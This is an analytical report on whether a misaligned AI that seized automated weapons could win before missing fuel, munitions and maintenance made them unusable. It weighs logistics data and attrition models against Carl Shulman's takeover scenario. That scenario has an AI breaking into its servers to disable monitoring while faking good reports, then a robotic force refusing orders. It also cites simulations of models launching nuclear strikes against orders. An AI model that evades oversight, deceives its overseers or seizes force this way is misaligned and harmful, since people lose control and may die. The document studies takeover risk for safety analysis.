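# Could a misaligned AI win with seized weapons that work only briefly?

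## The scenario and the dispute

A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals differ from those of the people who built it or depend on it. Much of the writing on AI risk is about how such a system could gain power over people. In one common scenario, countries in an arms race automate their armed forces, and the AI that runs those forces turns out to be misaligned. At some point it stops obeying, and from then on it controls the weapons in practice. This report calls an AI in that position the captor.

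A misaligned AI that seized an army's weapons would have trouble keeping them working. Aircraft burn fuel, launchers run out of ammunition, engines and sensors wear out, and people deliver the replacements and do nearly all of the repairs. After the seizure, those people would have strong reasons to stop. Some infer that the AI could not hold what it had seized. Others answer that it might not need to, because a few days of force could cause damage or extract concessions that people could not undo later. Both sides assume that the seizure succeeds and disagree about what would follow.

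Studies devoted to this question are hard to find and may not exist. Readers have to piece the debate together from writing on AI takeover, which contains little about fuel and spare parts, and from military studies, which cover both at length but assume that people command each side.

### Shulman's early and late branches

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, asked Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run risks of AI, how misaligned AI could concretely take over. Shulman's account starts on the servers where the AI runs. People use software to train, monitor and correct an AI, so an AI able to break into those servers could disable these tools without anyone noticing. The reports would still look good, so people would keep building.

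In this scenario, the AIs then wait while people build more chip factories, computers and robots, and eventually a robotic military that dwarfs any force under direct human control. Much of that military might be only months old when the takeover happens. Someone gives it an order, the largely automated force does not carry it out, and no human force can do anything about it.

Shulman thinks distrust would drive countries to build up robotic industry despite the danger. The United States, the European Union, Russia and China would all prefer that no AI overthrew their governments, but any power that sat out a huge industrial expansion would be helpless against one that had gone through it. A country with a lead of a year or two can put off the dangerous part, but Shulman expects that restraint to weaken as its rivals draw close. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict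 and AI Risk*, look for a similar pressure in smaller wars. Haste and scarcity could push a government to deploy an AI it cannot control, and a shortage of capable officials could lead it to give that AI more authority. They call this the most speculative part of their paper, and it depends on such governments getting access to very capable AI.

In Shulman's other branch, the AIs move early, before the robot industry exists. He suggests they might do so because AIs may be competing with one another over when the takeover happens, and one that expects a newer model to replace it loses by waiting. Delay also gives people time to discover what is going on. For this branch he focuses on cyberattacks, biological weapons and bargains with human factions, since these require knowledge more than stocks of equipment.

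Patel asks whether the AIs' reliance on complex global supply chains would make them easy to disrupt. Shulman says it depends on when the AIs reveal themselves. If they have waited, the supply chains have already built everything a fully automated industry requires, so the dependence gives people little protection. If the AIs have revealed themselves early, the dependence does constrain them, mainly because large server farms are easy to find and vulnerable to attack. He calls this a relative weakness and puts more hope in governments using supply chains to regulate the race while they still can.

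In the late case, an army supplied by robot mines, refineries and factories can keep fighting when people stop work, so supply is not in dispute. The dispute is about a version of the early case that falls between Shulman's two cases, in which the weapons are automated enough for an AI to seize but the supply behind them is still mostly human. Whether the world passes through such a period depends on what militaries automate first.

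### Military autonomy in late 2026

In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy defines lethal autonomous weapons as those that find, choose and attack a target with no human operator involved in those steps. A land mine arguably meets this definition. The new feature is the ability to pick a target nobody specified in advance while adapting to the surroundings.

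The monitoring project Autonomous Weapons Watch, whose findings appear in Vesti.bg's *ООН настоява за ограничения на автономните оръжия*, knew of no weapon in routine use in August 2026 that ran by itself from first detection to final hit. Usually, an operator chooses the area or general target and AI steers the last stretch. There are also isolated cases of greater autonomy. Analysts cited by Gulf News have noted autonomous weapons in Russia's war on Ukraine and in American attacks on Iran. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that, around mid-2024, Ukrainian forces tested drones that killed Russian soldiers without human oversight.

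Individual drones may matter less to this scenario than the software that directs them, since an AI that controlled planning and tasking would not need each drone to be clever. Automation has also gone further in this software than in the drones themselves. Rickli cites the war against Iran, in which American forces struck as many as 1,000 targets a day, as a sign of how far AI has moved into choosing targets. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe command software that assigns tasks to drones automatically, and they expect partnerships between defence contractors and AI companies to bring the most capable general AI models into such tools. They also cite simulations in which language models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, though a model's behaviour in a text role-play is weak evidence of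 how a fielded system would behave.

A test by the startup Scout AI suggests how AI models and weapons might work together. According to Jacobs in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, someone entered a command phrase, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and passed parts of it to smaller models aboard a ground vehicle and several drones. One drone then blew up a test truck. No one intervened in real time. The company estimated that the system needed at least another year of development.

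The number of military drones is growing quickly. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, spoke in October of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems, drones that destroy themselves when they hit, this year and millions in years to come (Military Times, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, 2026). He had already announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of robotic systems across all the services (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The officials preparing the command want it to have an initial capability by October 1, 2027. They wrote in a memo that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not legislate in time (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The aim is to bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters.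 That makes sense for an army, but it could also leave fewer separate systems for an AI to compromise in order to seize the whole force.

In January, China's defence ministry called swarms of autonomous drones the new face of modern war, according to LB.ua's *В ООН обговорить заборону автономної зброї зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), which cites the news agency AFP. Diplomacy has done little to slow any of this. A week of UN talks in Geneva ended on November 21 with an agreement to keep working on a possible accord until 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The forum works by consensus, so any one country can block a text.

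Automation is reaching supply more slowly than weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the US Army's guidance of October 1, which calls for autonomous units in sustainment and engineering as well as in armour and aviation, and for faster fielding of autonomous resupply boats by fiscal year 2028. The Pentagon's budget request for drones also includes $13.5 billion for "contested logistics", which means moving supplies under attack. These programmes automate delivery, but people still refine the fuel and make the parts that a robot boat carries. If weapons continue to be automated ahead of the industry that supports them, the world will pass through the early case and could stay there for some years. It is not fully there yet, since most weapons still need an operator for at least part of the job.

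### What destroying and holding demand

Sustainment is the fuel, parts, munitions, repair and skilled labour that keep weapons working. Degradation is the gradual or sudden loss of a force's usable strength when sustainment fails. The usability window is the time from the seizure until the weapons can no longer do the job the captor needs. One arsenal can have several windows at once because the window depends on the job.

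An AI that has seized armed drones could destroy a bridge in a few flights, each using one load of fuel and one warhead. The bridge would stay down even if no drone flew again. To hold the bridge so that only its own vehicles can cross, the AI would have to keep drones flying, because anyone could cross once the flights stopped. If a drone can stay up for two hours, keeping one overhead around the clock takes twelve flights a day, or 360 in a thirty-day month. Every flight needs fuel or a fresh battery, and someone or something has to inspect the drone between flights and replace it when it breaks.

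Destroying the bridge is a small example of a decisive action, a use of force whose result lasts after the weapons stop working. How long it lasts depends partly on the other side. Engineers with a floating bridge could reopen the crossing in days, and the captor would then have to strike again with whatever it had left. One-way drones, the kind Hegseth wants by the million, are far better suited to destroying the bridge than to keeping the crossing closed, because they need no return trip or repair between flights but each can strike only once.

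Patel raised the human version of this with Shulman, pointing out that the Taliban and the Viet Cong beat the United States despite having old weapons and poor societies behind them. Shulman replied that American technology could destroy any fixed position in both wars, but the occupiers could not put down an insurgency fought person to person within the legal, ethical and reputational limits on them. He does not expect AI to share that weakness, because it could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of phones and respond to any rebellion at once. That may be right in the situation he describes, where the AI already holds the territory and controls the sky. Surveillance would help a captor with a failing supply line much less, because even after locating a rebel, the captor would still have to get working forces to the spot, day after day.

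### The two arguments

Logistics scepticism is the view that degradation would leave a captor too weak to keep what it took. Put as premises, with the question that each one raises, the case runs:

1. In the early case people provide most of the sustainment for the seized weapons, and they would withhold it, so the usability window is short. How long do captured weapons stay usable?
2. A force that is losing strength and cannot replace it can achieve only limited things, even inside the window. How much can a shrinking force do?
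3. Whatever the captor gains, it keeps only as long as it can defend it by force. Would others in fact contest those gains, or might they leave them alone?
4. The captor cannot put anything in place of the seized weapons before the window closes. What would have to take over, and how soon?

So the captor loses what it took.

The counter-argument accepts that the weapons run down:

5. At the moment of seizure the force is at or near full strength, and its decline takes time.
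6. Some uses of force are decisive actions. There are three main candidates, and each needs its own examination: an opening attack that leaves the opponent's armed forces unable to fight back effectively, the destruction of people's wider capacity to organise and recover, and a threat that governments give in to before the weapons fail.
7. The captor can complete at least one of these inside the window, with the force it actually has.
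8. Something other than the seized weapons then secures the gains before people recover.

So a short window can be enough.

The two sides disagree most directly about premises 3 and 6. If force can produce results that need no further defending, the AI may have won even if its weapons run out of fuel on the tenth day. A sceptic can accept this and still dispute premise 7, because an action that would be decisive in principle may be too big for the seized arsenal. A sceptic can also dispute premise 8, because people with a ruined army still have hands and tools.

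The two sides also have different burdens of proof. The strong form of logistics scepticism claims that every use the captor might make of its weapons would fail, so a single use that works would refute it. The counter-argument needs only one use that works, but premises 5 to 8 must all be true of that use, with the same weapons and in the same few days or weeks. Someone who thinks each premise fairly likely could still reasonably doubt that all four are true together. How much doubt is reasonable depends first on how long the weapons remain usable.

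## How long captured weapons stay usable

A seized aircraft might have enough fuel for one flight, parts that will last a few dozen more, and an airframe good for another twenty years. It stops being usable when the captor runs out of any one thing it needs and cannot replace. Premise 1 of the sceptical case is that this happens quickly. Some weapons would become unusable within a day, while others could sit in a bunker for years and still work.

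No one has observed an AI trying to run a captured arsenal, so the closest evidence comes from arsenals that changed hands or lost their foreign support: Afghan aircraft in 2021, Iran's American-made fighters after 1979 and Syria's stocks in December 2024. The people who held those weapons could still refuel them, load them and do basic mechanical work, so these cases probably overstate how long an AI without human help could keep captured weapons usable.

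### Fuel and loading

Fuel and battery charge run out first. A parked drone with a full tank or a charged battery can fly once before it needs refueling or recharging. The base may store enough fuel for weeks, but people usually have to drive the fuel truck and connect the hose, and ground crews have to bring bombs from storage and attach them to the aircraft. If these people leave on the day of the seizure, the AI can use only the fuel and weapons already loaded, unless it has other people or machines to load more. Any weapon that has to fly more than once could become unusable within hours or days.

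A loaded missile launcher or a fuelled one-way drone needs no further attention before its first use, so this problem affects only later attacks. The robotic resupply that the US Army is seeking would ease the problem only if machines also pumped the fuel and loaded the weapons on delivery.

### Destruction from outside

The former owner, or a worried neighbour, can shorten the time that captured weapons stay usable by destroying or retaking them. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in Syria in December 2024, Israel tried to keep the Syrian arsenal from the new authorities. Israel's military, the IDF, counted about 480 strikes in two days, according to NDTV's *Israeli Army Says Conducted About 480 Strikes In Syria In 48 hours*. Aircraft carried out more than 350 strikes, and missile ships hit two ports where 15 Syrian naval vessels were docked, according to an IDF statement (2024). ACLED's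 *Israeli airstrikes reach an all-time high after Assad regime falls* (2024) estimates, based on Israel's own account, that 70% to 80% of the old regime's strategic capabilities were destroyed in the first 48 hours.

Israel had an easy target, though. Assad's army had just collapsed, and few people remained to move, hide or defend the weapons. A captor with working air defences and mobile launchers would be harder to disarm, and it would have a strong reason to use its weapons before it lost them. Israel also still had its air force. A country that had lost most of its strike aircraft to a captor might be unable to attempt a similar campaign, and its allies or rivals would have to do it instead. A captor that has seized only part of a force therefore faces the greatest risk of having its weapons destroyed early.

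### Munitions

Missiles that survive the first days stay usable for a long time. In April 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated how much ammunition US forces had left after 39 days of bombing Iran. The inventories are secret, so CSIS's *Last Rounds?* reconstructs them from budget documents, counting missiles delivered since fiscal year 2005 and assuming that a missile lasts 20 years in storage. The assumption is rough, but even a fraction of 20 years would be far longer than any period in dispute here, so a captor would run out of missiles long before they expired.

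How soon captured weapons run out depends on the rate of fire. US forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks, long-range cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines, in those 39 days, or about 26 a day. CSIS estimates the prewar stock at about 3,100 (Altman, 2026, *Severity Of America's Depleted Advanced Weapons Stockpiles Detailed In New Report*). At that rate, the whole stock would last roughly four months.

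A captor could not count on using the whole stock, however, because missiles in depots must be loaded before they can be fired. Warships cannot yet reload Tomahawks at sea and have to return to port. CSIS estimates that a destroyer or cruiser typically carries between 10 and 61 of them, and a guided-missile submarine can carry up to 154. The 1,000 or so that US forces fired may have been nearly all the Tomahawks available in the region. A captured destroyer could use up its Tomahawks on the first day and would then have little means of striking far inland, even if it stayed afloat.

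Defensive missiles could run out even sooner, since the opponent largely decides how many the defender must fire. Altman cites CSIS estimates that US forces used between 1,060 and 1,430 of about 2,500 Patriot interceptors during the campaign, and between 190 and 290 of about 400 interceptors for THAAD, a system that shoots down ballistic missiles. A THAAD battery has six launchers with eight interceptors each, so it can fire 48 before reloading. CSIS sees no good substitute for these weapons against ballistic missiles. A captor that expected retaliation would have to consider its supply of interceptors as well as its means of attack.

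Ordinary bombs are far more plentiful. A kit costing about $66,000 turns an unguided bomb into a guided one, and US forces relied increasingly on such short-range weapons once they had destroyed much of Iran's air defence. To use them in large numbers, a force needs control of the air, aircraft that can fly day after day, and people to fit the kits. The captor's largest stock of ammunition would therefore depend on aircraft, which are among the first weapons to degrade when support stops.

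The captor also could not expect new missiles in time. CSIS estimated in April that the United States would need one to four years to rebuild its stocks of seven key munitions. Its May follow-up, *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, widened that range, from a few months for the Precision Strike Missile, a ground-launched weapon US forces had only begun to stock, to late 2030 for the Tomahawk. US forces were firing a year's worth of recent Tomahawk production, fewer than 200 missiles, about every eight days. New funding would not increase supply quickly, because the first missiles from the Navy's fiscal year 2027 request would arrive in March 2030. All these estimates assume willing workers and functioning suppliers.

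### Maintenance and data

Aircraft that fly often need mechanics within weeks. The best-documented case is the Afghan Air Force, which the United States equipped and largely maintained through contractors. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, a US government watchdog, reported in *Afghan Air Forces* (2022) that Afghans did 95% of the maintenance on the Mi-17, a Russian-made helicopter they had used for years, but 30% or less on the American-made Black Hawk helicopter. In January 2021 the Western command that advised the force judged that none of the force's aircraft types would stay combat effective for more than a few months without contractors.

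The contractors then began to leave. SIGAR's *Report to the United States Congress* (2021) counts 409 maintenance contractors in April and 101 in June, excluding those who worked on the Mi-17. The share of Black Hawks ready to fly fell from 77% in April and May to 39% in June. Over the same months, the rate for the AC-208, a small armed plane, fell from 93% to 63%.

The Afghans still logged about 11,300 flight hours between April and June, almost the same as in the previous quarter, partly by flying every aircraft type at least 25% past its recommended maintenance interval. Delaying maintenance can keep an air force flying at the same rate for a while, but it wears out the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Set Up Afghans for Failure* reports that as some aircraft became unavailable, crews flew the others harder, and those wore out faster too.

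Accounts of the next few weeks differ. According to SpaceWar, the Afghan MP Haji Ajmal Rahmani told members of the US Congress in July that a third of the 150-aircraft fleet was grounded and that the air force had run out of laser-guided munitions. *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force* quotes a former senior Afghan officer who recalled that aircraft stopped flying once they were damaged in battle or needed maintenance, and that 60% of the Black Hawks were grounded within months. But RFE/RL's *Taliban Effort To Resurrect Afghan Air Force Runs Into Turbulence* reports that SIGAR counted 131 of 162 aircraft as airworthy just before the government fell in August. The accounts may differ partly because an airworthy aircraft is not necessarily ready for combat.

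These figures are only a rough guide to a captor's prospects. The Afghan aircraft were also suffering from battle damage and overuse, so the contractors' departure does not explain the whole drop. But the contractors left over several months and Afghan mechanics took on some of their work, which delayed the decline that advisers had predicted, whereas a captor could lose all its mechanics at once. A captor might also be more willing to fly worn-out machines, particularly if no one is aboard. The evidence suggests that the need for routine maintenance limits a campaign of weeks or months but does little to stop a captor in its first few days.

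Losing data can have a faster effect. Former officials interviewed for SIGAR's 2023 study of why the Afghan forces collapsed had little access to the computer system that tracked supplies, because American-funded contractors controlled it. After the contractors left, Afghan staff had almost no way to see the inventory. A former interior ministry official said the ministry had what it needed but did not know where it was. A captor that had broken into the military's networks would probably avoid this problem, but it could still lose the software updates and fresh data that manufacturers and government offices supply for modern weapons. Its aircraft would still fly the next morning, but their information would go out of date as the opponent changed frequencies, positions and tactics. The Afghan experience does not show how fast that would happen.

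As the Taliban advanced in August 2021, pilots flew about a quarter of the Afghan air force's aircraft to Uzbekistan and Tajikistan, and departing Western forces disabled dozens more. The Taliban seized what was left. Amu TV cites a Pentagon count of at least 78 aircraft and 9,524 air-to-ground munitions left behind. About two years into Taliban rule, Lukas Müller, who wrote a history of the Afghan air force, told RFE/RL that roughly 50 planes and helicopters were operational. They carried troops, officials and aid. At least five military aircraft had been in accidents, and Müller knew of no verified use in combat.

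The most widely used helicopter in the Taliban fleet was the Mi-17, which Afghans already knew how to repair. The Black Hawks did worse, with 36 in the old air force at the start of 2021 and, by Müller's estimate, six to eight still in use in 2025, according to Militarnyi's *The Taliban have managed to restore some of the UH-60A Black Hawks*. So the Taliban used the captured fleet for years of transport but apparently very little fighting. The same captured aircraft could stay usable for a long time for moving cargo but only briefly for air attack.

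### Spare parts

Spare parts can take years to run out if the owner still has people to fit them. Iran ordered 80 F-14 fighters and Phoenix missiles from the United States in the 1970s. Many technicians left after the 1979 revolution, and as war with Iraq approached in September 1980, most of the 77 remaining aircraft could not fly or had radars that did not work. Within days of the first clashes, about a dozen were back on patrol. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Persian Cats*, which draws on interviews with Iranian pilots, Iran tried to keep about 60 operational, but this number fell to 40 by 1984 and 25 by 1986.

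CIA's *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* (1984) gives a far lower estimate of 14 to 20 working F-14s at the end of 1983. The CIA analysts looked for signs of activity around each aircraft in overhead images. They treated fighters in covered shelters as out of action, so they may have missed some. The pilots' numbers may be too high, because they had reason to remember their service favorably. By either estimate, Iran still had some working F-14s several years after American support ended.

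The two sources also disagree about the cause. The magazine blames heavy flying and a lack of qualified maintenance staff, and rejects the common view that spare parts were the problem. The CIA lists parts, combat damage and staff shortages. It says a major overhaul of an F-4, another American-made fighter, took four to six months, up from two or three before the war.

The number of fighters of all types had fallen from about 450 before the war to between 61 and 77. Another wartime CIA assessment gives a similar total, with nearly 200 aircraft lost in combat and almost as many grounded for lack of parts and other maintenance. By then the air force could raid unarmed tankers and lightly defended targets but could not keep up an air campaign.

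Iran made its F-14s last longer by using them sparingly. Commanders kept them mainly to defend important sites such as the oil terminal at Khark Island, and when the F-14s did appear, Iraqi aircraft usually stayed out of the area for several weeks. An AI could make seized weapons last in the same way, but it would get less force from them each day and give its opponents more time to recover.

Iran had received 284 Phoenix missiles by late 1978, but in 1986 it had to stop using them because it lacked the thermal batteries that power them in flight. That was only about eight years after the deliveries, so 20 years may be too high an estimate of shelf life when nobody can replace the parts that age fastest.

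The aircraft themselves lasted much longer, and some still remained after 47 years without official American support. In March 2026 Israel announced a strike on F-14s at Isfahan, a base believed to hold all that were left, according to The Aviationist's *Israeli Air Force Strikes Iranian F-14 Tomcat Fleet at Isfahan Air Base* (2026). Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026) reports that the attacks may have destroyed the last of the fleet.

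### Missiles, drones, aircraft and ships compared

One-way drones can sit in storage like missiles, while reusable drones need much the same upkeep as aircraft, although they have no pilot to train or rescue. Published figures for one-way drones cover range more than how long a fleet lasts. According to CSIS, LUCAS, a $35,000 American attack drone with a 40-pound warhead, has a range of roughly 500 miles, while the small first-person-view drones common in Ukraine can fly about 20 miles. An AI that seized thousands of the small drones could do great damage near where they are stored, but would need trucks or another carrier to use them elsewhere.

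| Weapon | What probably ends its use | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Stored missiles | Firing the loaded ones, with no one to reload | About 20 years in storage; more than 1,000 Tomahawks fired in 39 days (CSIS) |
| One-way drones | Each flies once; range limits where | Range of about 20 to 500 miles, depending on type (CSIS) |
| Combat aircraft | Refuelling and loading within days, then maintenance | About 40% of Iran's F-14s combat-ready on average during the war (Air & Space Magazine) |
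| Warships | Empty missile cells, or fuel | 10 to 61 Tomahawks on a destroyer or cruiser, reloaded in port (CSIS) |

Warships would seem to stay usable the longest. They carry their own fuel and workshops, and CSIS notes that they can stay ready to fire for extended periods. But much of that endurance depends on the crew, who repair pumps, fight fires and keep the engines running. On a seized ship, those sailors would also have the best chance of stopping the captor. A ship built to sail without a crew would avoid this problem, but no one would be aboard to fix faults.

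### Stripping some machines to save others

One reply to the sceptic is that a captor with hundreds of machines can take parts from broken ones instead of needing new parts. This helps when machines fail for different reasons. Suppose four aircraft out of ten cannot fly, two because of their engines and two because of their radars. Mechanics can move the working engines from the pair with broken radars into the other pair, so that eight aircraft fly instead of six. If all four have the same broken pump, stripping them gains nothing, because none of them has a working one.

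Iran may have kept a few more aircraft working by stripping others for parts. The CIA had expected the number of working aircraft to fall in late 1983, but it rose slightly. The agency guessed that Iran had become better at stripping derelicts for parts, or had started flying aircraft with some systems out of order, in which case the extra aircraft would have been less capable. Mitzer and Oliemans (2021) described a row of eighteen Black Hawks in Afghanistan that were awaiting repair or damaged beyond it, and expected any that were beyond repair to be used for parts. Four years later the Taliban had perhaps eight Black Hawks flying. A shortage of pilots and mechanics may be part of the reason there weren't more, so this number doesn't show how many helicopters the parts could have supported.

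Stripping aircraft for parts also takes labour, because someone has to remove the good part from one aircraft and the bad part from another, then fit and test the good one. Iran did much of this work at a state-owned aerospace company over several years. A captor with only days and no mechanics could not start this work.

### Replacing lost expertise

The other reply is that an AI could supply the knowledge that was lost when trained people left. This is plausible, and in some of these cases knowledge was what was scarcest. The Taliban captured two A-29 light attack aircraft intact at Mazar-e Sharif, but the pilots qualified to fly them had fled or gone into hiding, according to Oryx (2022), a website that tracks military equipment. An AI that could fly the aircraft would not have needed those pilots. Leaders of an Afghan special operations air unit expected their mechanics to need about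 six years to move from the Mi-17 to the Black Hawk. An AI able to diagnose faults and talk an untrained worker through repairs might shorten that a lot. And if the magazine account of Iran's F-14s is right, better-trained staff could have kept many more of them flying without new parts.

A captor that knows how to maintain an aircraft still needs people or capable robots there to do the physical work. In April 2021 the Afghan force had 198 contractors working on its Black Hawks, about five for each helicopter. Good instructions could make each worker more productive, and might let people with little training do much of the job. In the early case, robots cannot yet do most of this work, so the captor would have to persuade or force people to do it, and they could do it badly on purpose.

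Knowledge alone would not let an AI restock the missile cells either. CSIS expects the first delivery of the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile, to take 36 months from the signing of a contract, even with production already at its maximum rate. An AI might shorten that wait somewhat by planning the work better, but it would still need the factory, its suppliers and someone to run the machines.

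Under either reply, the AI still has no new supply of fuel, munitions, batteries or workers, and stripping machines for parts leaves it with fewer each time. Until it finds another source of supply, it won't have many more usable weapons than were ready when it seized them.

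## How much a shrinking force can achieve

The sceptic's second premise is that a shrinking force can achieve only a limited amount. Two simple models help show where the limits lie. The first counts the attacks a force can make before it runs down. The second shows why one large attack on a defended opponent can do more than two attacks half the size.

### Attacks before the force runs down

Suppose the captor starts by making S attacks a day, and that this rate then falls by the same percentage every day. A time constant, τ (tau), sets the speed of the fall. After τ days the rate is about 37% of S, and after 2τ days it is about 14%. By day T the captor has made this many attacks:

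Sτ(1 − e^(−T/τ))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. As T grows, the total approaches Sτ but never passes it. If each attack uses one munition, the total also cannot exceed M, the number of munitions the captor can load and fire.

The numbers in this example are invented. Let S be 1,000 attacks a day, close to the opening pace of American strikes on Iran reported in CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. Let τ be 5 days and M be 3,000 munitions, and suppose half of all attacks disable their target. With unlimited munitions, this captor could make almost 5,000 attacks. With only 3,000, it runs out after about 4.6 days, when its weapons could still make 400 attacks a day, and by then it has disabled at most 1,500 targets.

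The same force could be decisive against a small set of targets but only a nuisance against a large one. A captor that can disable 1,500 targets can shut down the whole of a system the opponent depends on if it has 1,200 targets, but only 15% of one that has 10,000, leaving 8,500 working.

Slower decay would not change either result. If τ doubles to 10 days, the captor uses up its munitions sooner. Faster decay matters once τ drops below 3 days, because Sτ is then smaller than M and the weapons fail before the captor has used all its munitions.

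| Time constant τ | Total attacks | Targets disabled, at most | What limits the captor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Almost 2,000 | Almost 1,000 | Decay |
| 5 days | 3,000, by day 4.6 | 1,500 | Munitions |
| 10 days | 3,000, by day 3.6 | 1,500 | Munitions |

If half its attacks succeed, the captor needs about 2,400 to disable 1,200 targets, so it would fail if the time constant τ were less than 2.4 days. Some real forces have declined that quickly. *Iranian Ballistic Missile Estimates* (Cicurel, 2025) estimates that Iran's missile fire typically fell 35% a day during its June 2025 war with Israel, a time constant of about 2.3 days. By Israeli estimates, Iran finished that war with 1,000 to 1,500 missiles but only about 100 of its 350 launchers, so decay had limited it more than its stock of missiles had. Asianet Newsable reported that in the 2026 war, the American general Dan Caine said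 Iranian missile launches had fallen 86% by the fifth day, which implies a time constant of about two days.

The decline in both wars was steep largely because opponents with working air forces were destroying the launchers. A captor's force would probably decline more slowly if it had only lost its mechanics. In this model, waiting for the weapons to break down does little good if the captor can fire most of its munitions in the first few days. Destroying the weapons during those days could do much more, if someone still has the means to do it.

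Iran's fire also never fell to zero. CSIS found that launches dropped quickly after the first four days, then rebounded slightly, and that the remaining launches were still damaging energy facilities in the war's third week. A smooth curve fitted to the first few days would miss this. A captor might likewise keep a few weapons working long after its main force was gone, though they would add little to the total number of attacks.

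### Repair

So far we have assumed that disabled targets stay disabled. Suppose instead that 2% of the targets still out of action return to use each day. After t days, a share of 0.98^t remains disabled, so half are back in use after about 35 days. If the system can do its main job with only a fifth of its targets working, it can do that job again after about 11 days.

The captor could use some of its force to keep the targets disabled. In the invented example, it has disabled all 1,200 early on the fourth day and has about 600 munitions left. People repair about 24 targets a day, and disabling those again takes about 48 attacks. The 600 munitions would last a little over 12 days, and by about day 15 the weapons would be too worn down to make 48 attacks a day anyway. The captor could therefore keep the whole system disabled for about two weeks, and half of it would be working again about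 five weeks later. If people repaired 10% of the targets a day instead of 2%, the same munitions would last two and a half days.

The burst gives the captor time, but the captor needs something else that can use it. How much time depends largely on what the burst hit. *Models, metrics, and their formulas for typical electric power system resilience events* (Dobson, 2023) describes how power grids recover, using curves that include the one used here. In a typical North American event, with 14 outages on high-voltage lines, half are fixed about five hours after the first repair. Dobson's formula puts 95% restoration at a little under three days. These events are mostly caused by ordinary faults and bad weather, and no one is attacking the repair crews.

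Deliberate damage has taken longer to fix, although repair times vary widely. Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Volgograd refinery on August 13 and 14, 2025, and it was back in full operation by August 25, according to *Have Ukrainian Drones Really Knocked Out 38% of Russia's Oil Refining Capacity?* (Vakulenko, 2025). Just over seven weeks after the ceasefire, Iran had cleared 50 of the 69 tunnel entrances that American and Israeli strikes had hit at its underground missile bases, using simple equipment such as bulldozers and dump trucks, according to a CNN investigation relayed by GDN Online. That is 72%, compared with 64% after 50 days at the invented rate of 2% a day, though Iran had begun digging during the war.

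Factories are harder to repair than tunnels. Lair, Hosford and colleagues reported in *Iranian Missile Production Infrastructure After Epic Fury* that Iran's main missile propellant plants were still out of action in satellite images taken months after the war. They think Iran could restart any one site within a year if it prioritised that site and could get the specialised equipment. A captor that destroyed such equipment would gain much more time per munition than one that blocked a tunnel entrance with rubble.

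Counting disabled targets can also exaggerate the harm. The refineries that Ukraine attacked in August and September 2025 had 38% of Russia's nominal refining capacity, but Vakulenko cites a fall in gasoline output of only about 10%. Most of the plants kept running in part, some had already made repairs, and Russia had spare capacity. He argues that each strike makes recovery harder, and he expected the outcome to depend on whether Ukraine could keep up the pace. By July 2026 Ukraine had hit all 30 of Russia's major refineries, and *Ukraine's refinery strikes settle into a routine of damage, repair and restart* (Aris, 2026) described the industry as battered but not broken. Ukraine has had a supply of new drones throughout, whereas a captor that could not replace its weapons would have to do lasting damage with its first few strikes.

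### Why one large attack can beat two small ones

In the decay model every attack has the same chance of success, whether the captor makes one that day or a thousand. This is a poor assumption when the opponent can shoot back at incoming missiles. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, offered a simple equation for this situation. Wayne Hughes taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School and wanted to compare warship designs. Older equations treated a naval battle as a steady exchange of gunfire. He treated missiles as arriving in salvos, meaning groups fired close together:

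ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

- A is the number of attacking units, such as ships or launchers.
- B is the number of defending units.
- α (alpha) is the number of well-aimed missiles that each attacker fires in one salvo.
- b₃ is the number of those missiles that each defender can destroy.
- b₁ is the number of hits that put one defender out of action.
- ΔB is the number of defenders that the salvo puts out of action. It cannot be less than zero or more than B.

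A force can achieve more by firing its missiles all at once than by spreading them over time. In another example with invented numbers, ten attackers with four missiles each face ten defenders. Each defender can stop two missiles per salvo, and two hits put a defender out of action. If the attackers fire all 40 missiles at once, the defenders stop 20, and the other 20 put all ten defenders out of action. If the attackers fire two salvos of 20 instead, the defenders stop every missile.

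Degradation makes this worse for a captor that waits. Once five of its ten launchers have failed, it can fire only 20 missiles at once and achieves nothing against these defenders. With a time constant of 5 days, its usability window against them would close after about three and a half days, though the launchers might remain dangerous to undefended targets for another week or more.

*Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) finds a similar threshold in a model of drone combat. The chance of losing a valuable target to a swarm drops sharply around a critical number of defending drones, though that number differs between versions of the model.

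Splitting the salvo fails in the example only because the ten defenders protect one another and have fresh interceptors each time. If each could protect only itself, the captor could aim its first 20 missiles at five of them. Those five would stop ten missiles, and the other ten would be just enough to disable all five. The second half of the salvo could then disable the rest. *Effective Attacks In The Salvo Combat Model* (Michael Armstrong, 2006) gives an example of how a weak attacker can benefit from concentrating its fire on fewer targets when defences are separate: six missiles destroy one ship, while three fired at each of two ships do no damage.

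Small salvos could also work by using up interceptors. If the ten defenders had only 20 between them, the first half-salvo would empty their launchers and the second would put all ten out of action. Cicurel thinks Iran was probably trying to exhaust Israel's interceptors when it switched from large waves of missiles to smaller, more frequent ones in June 2025.

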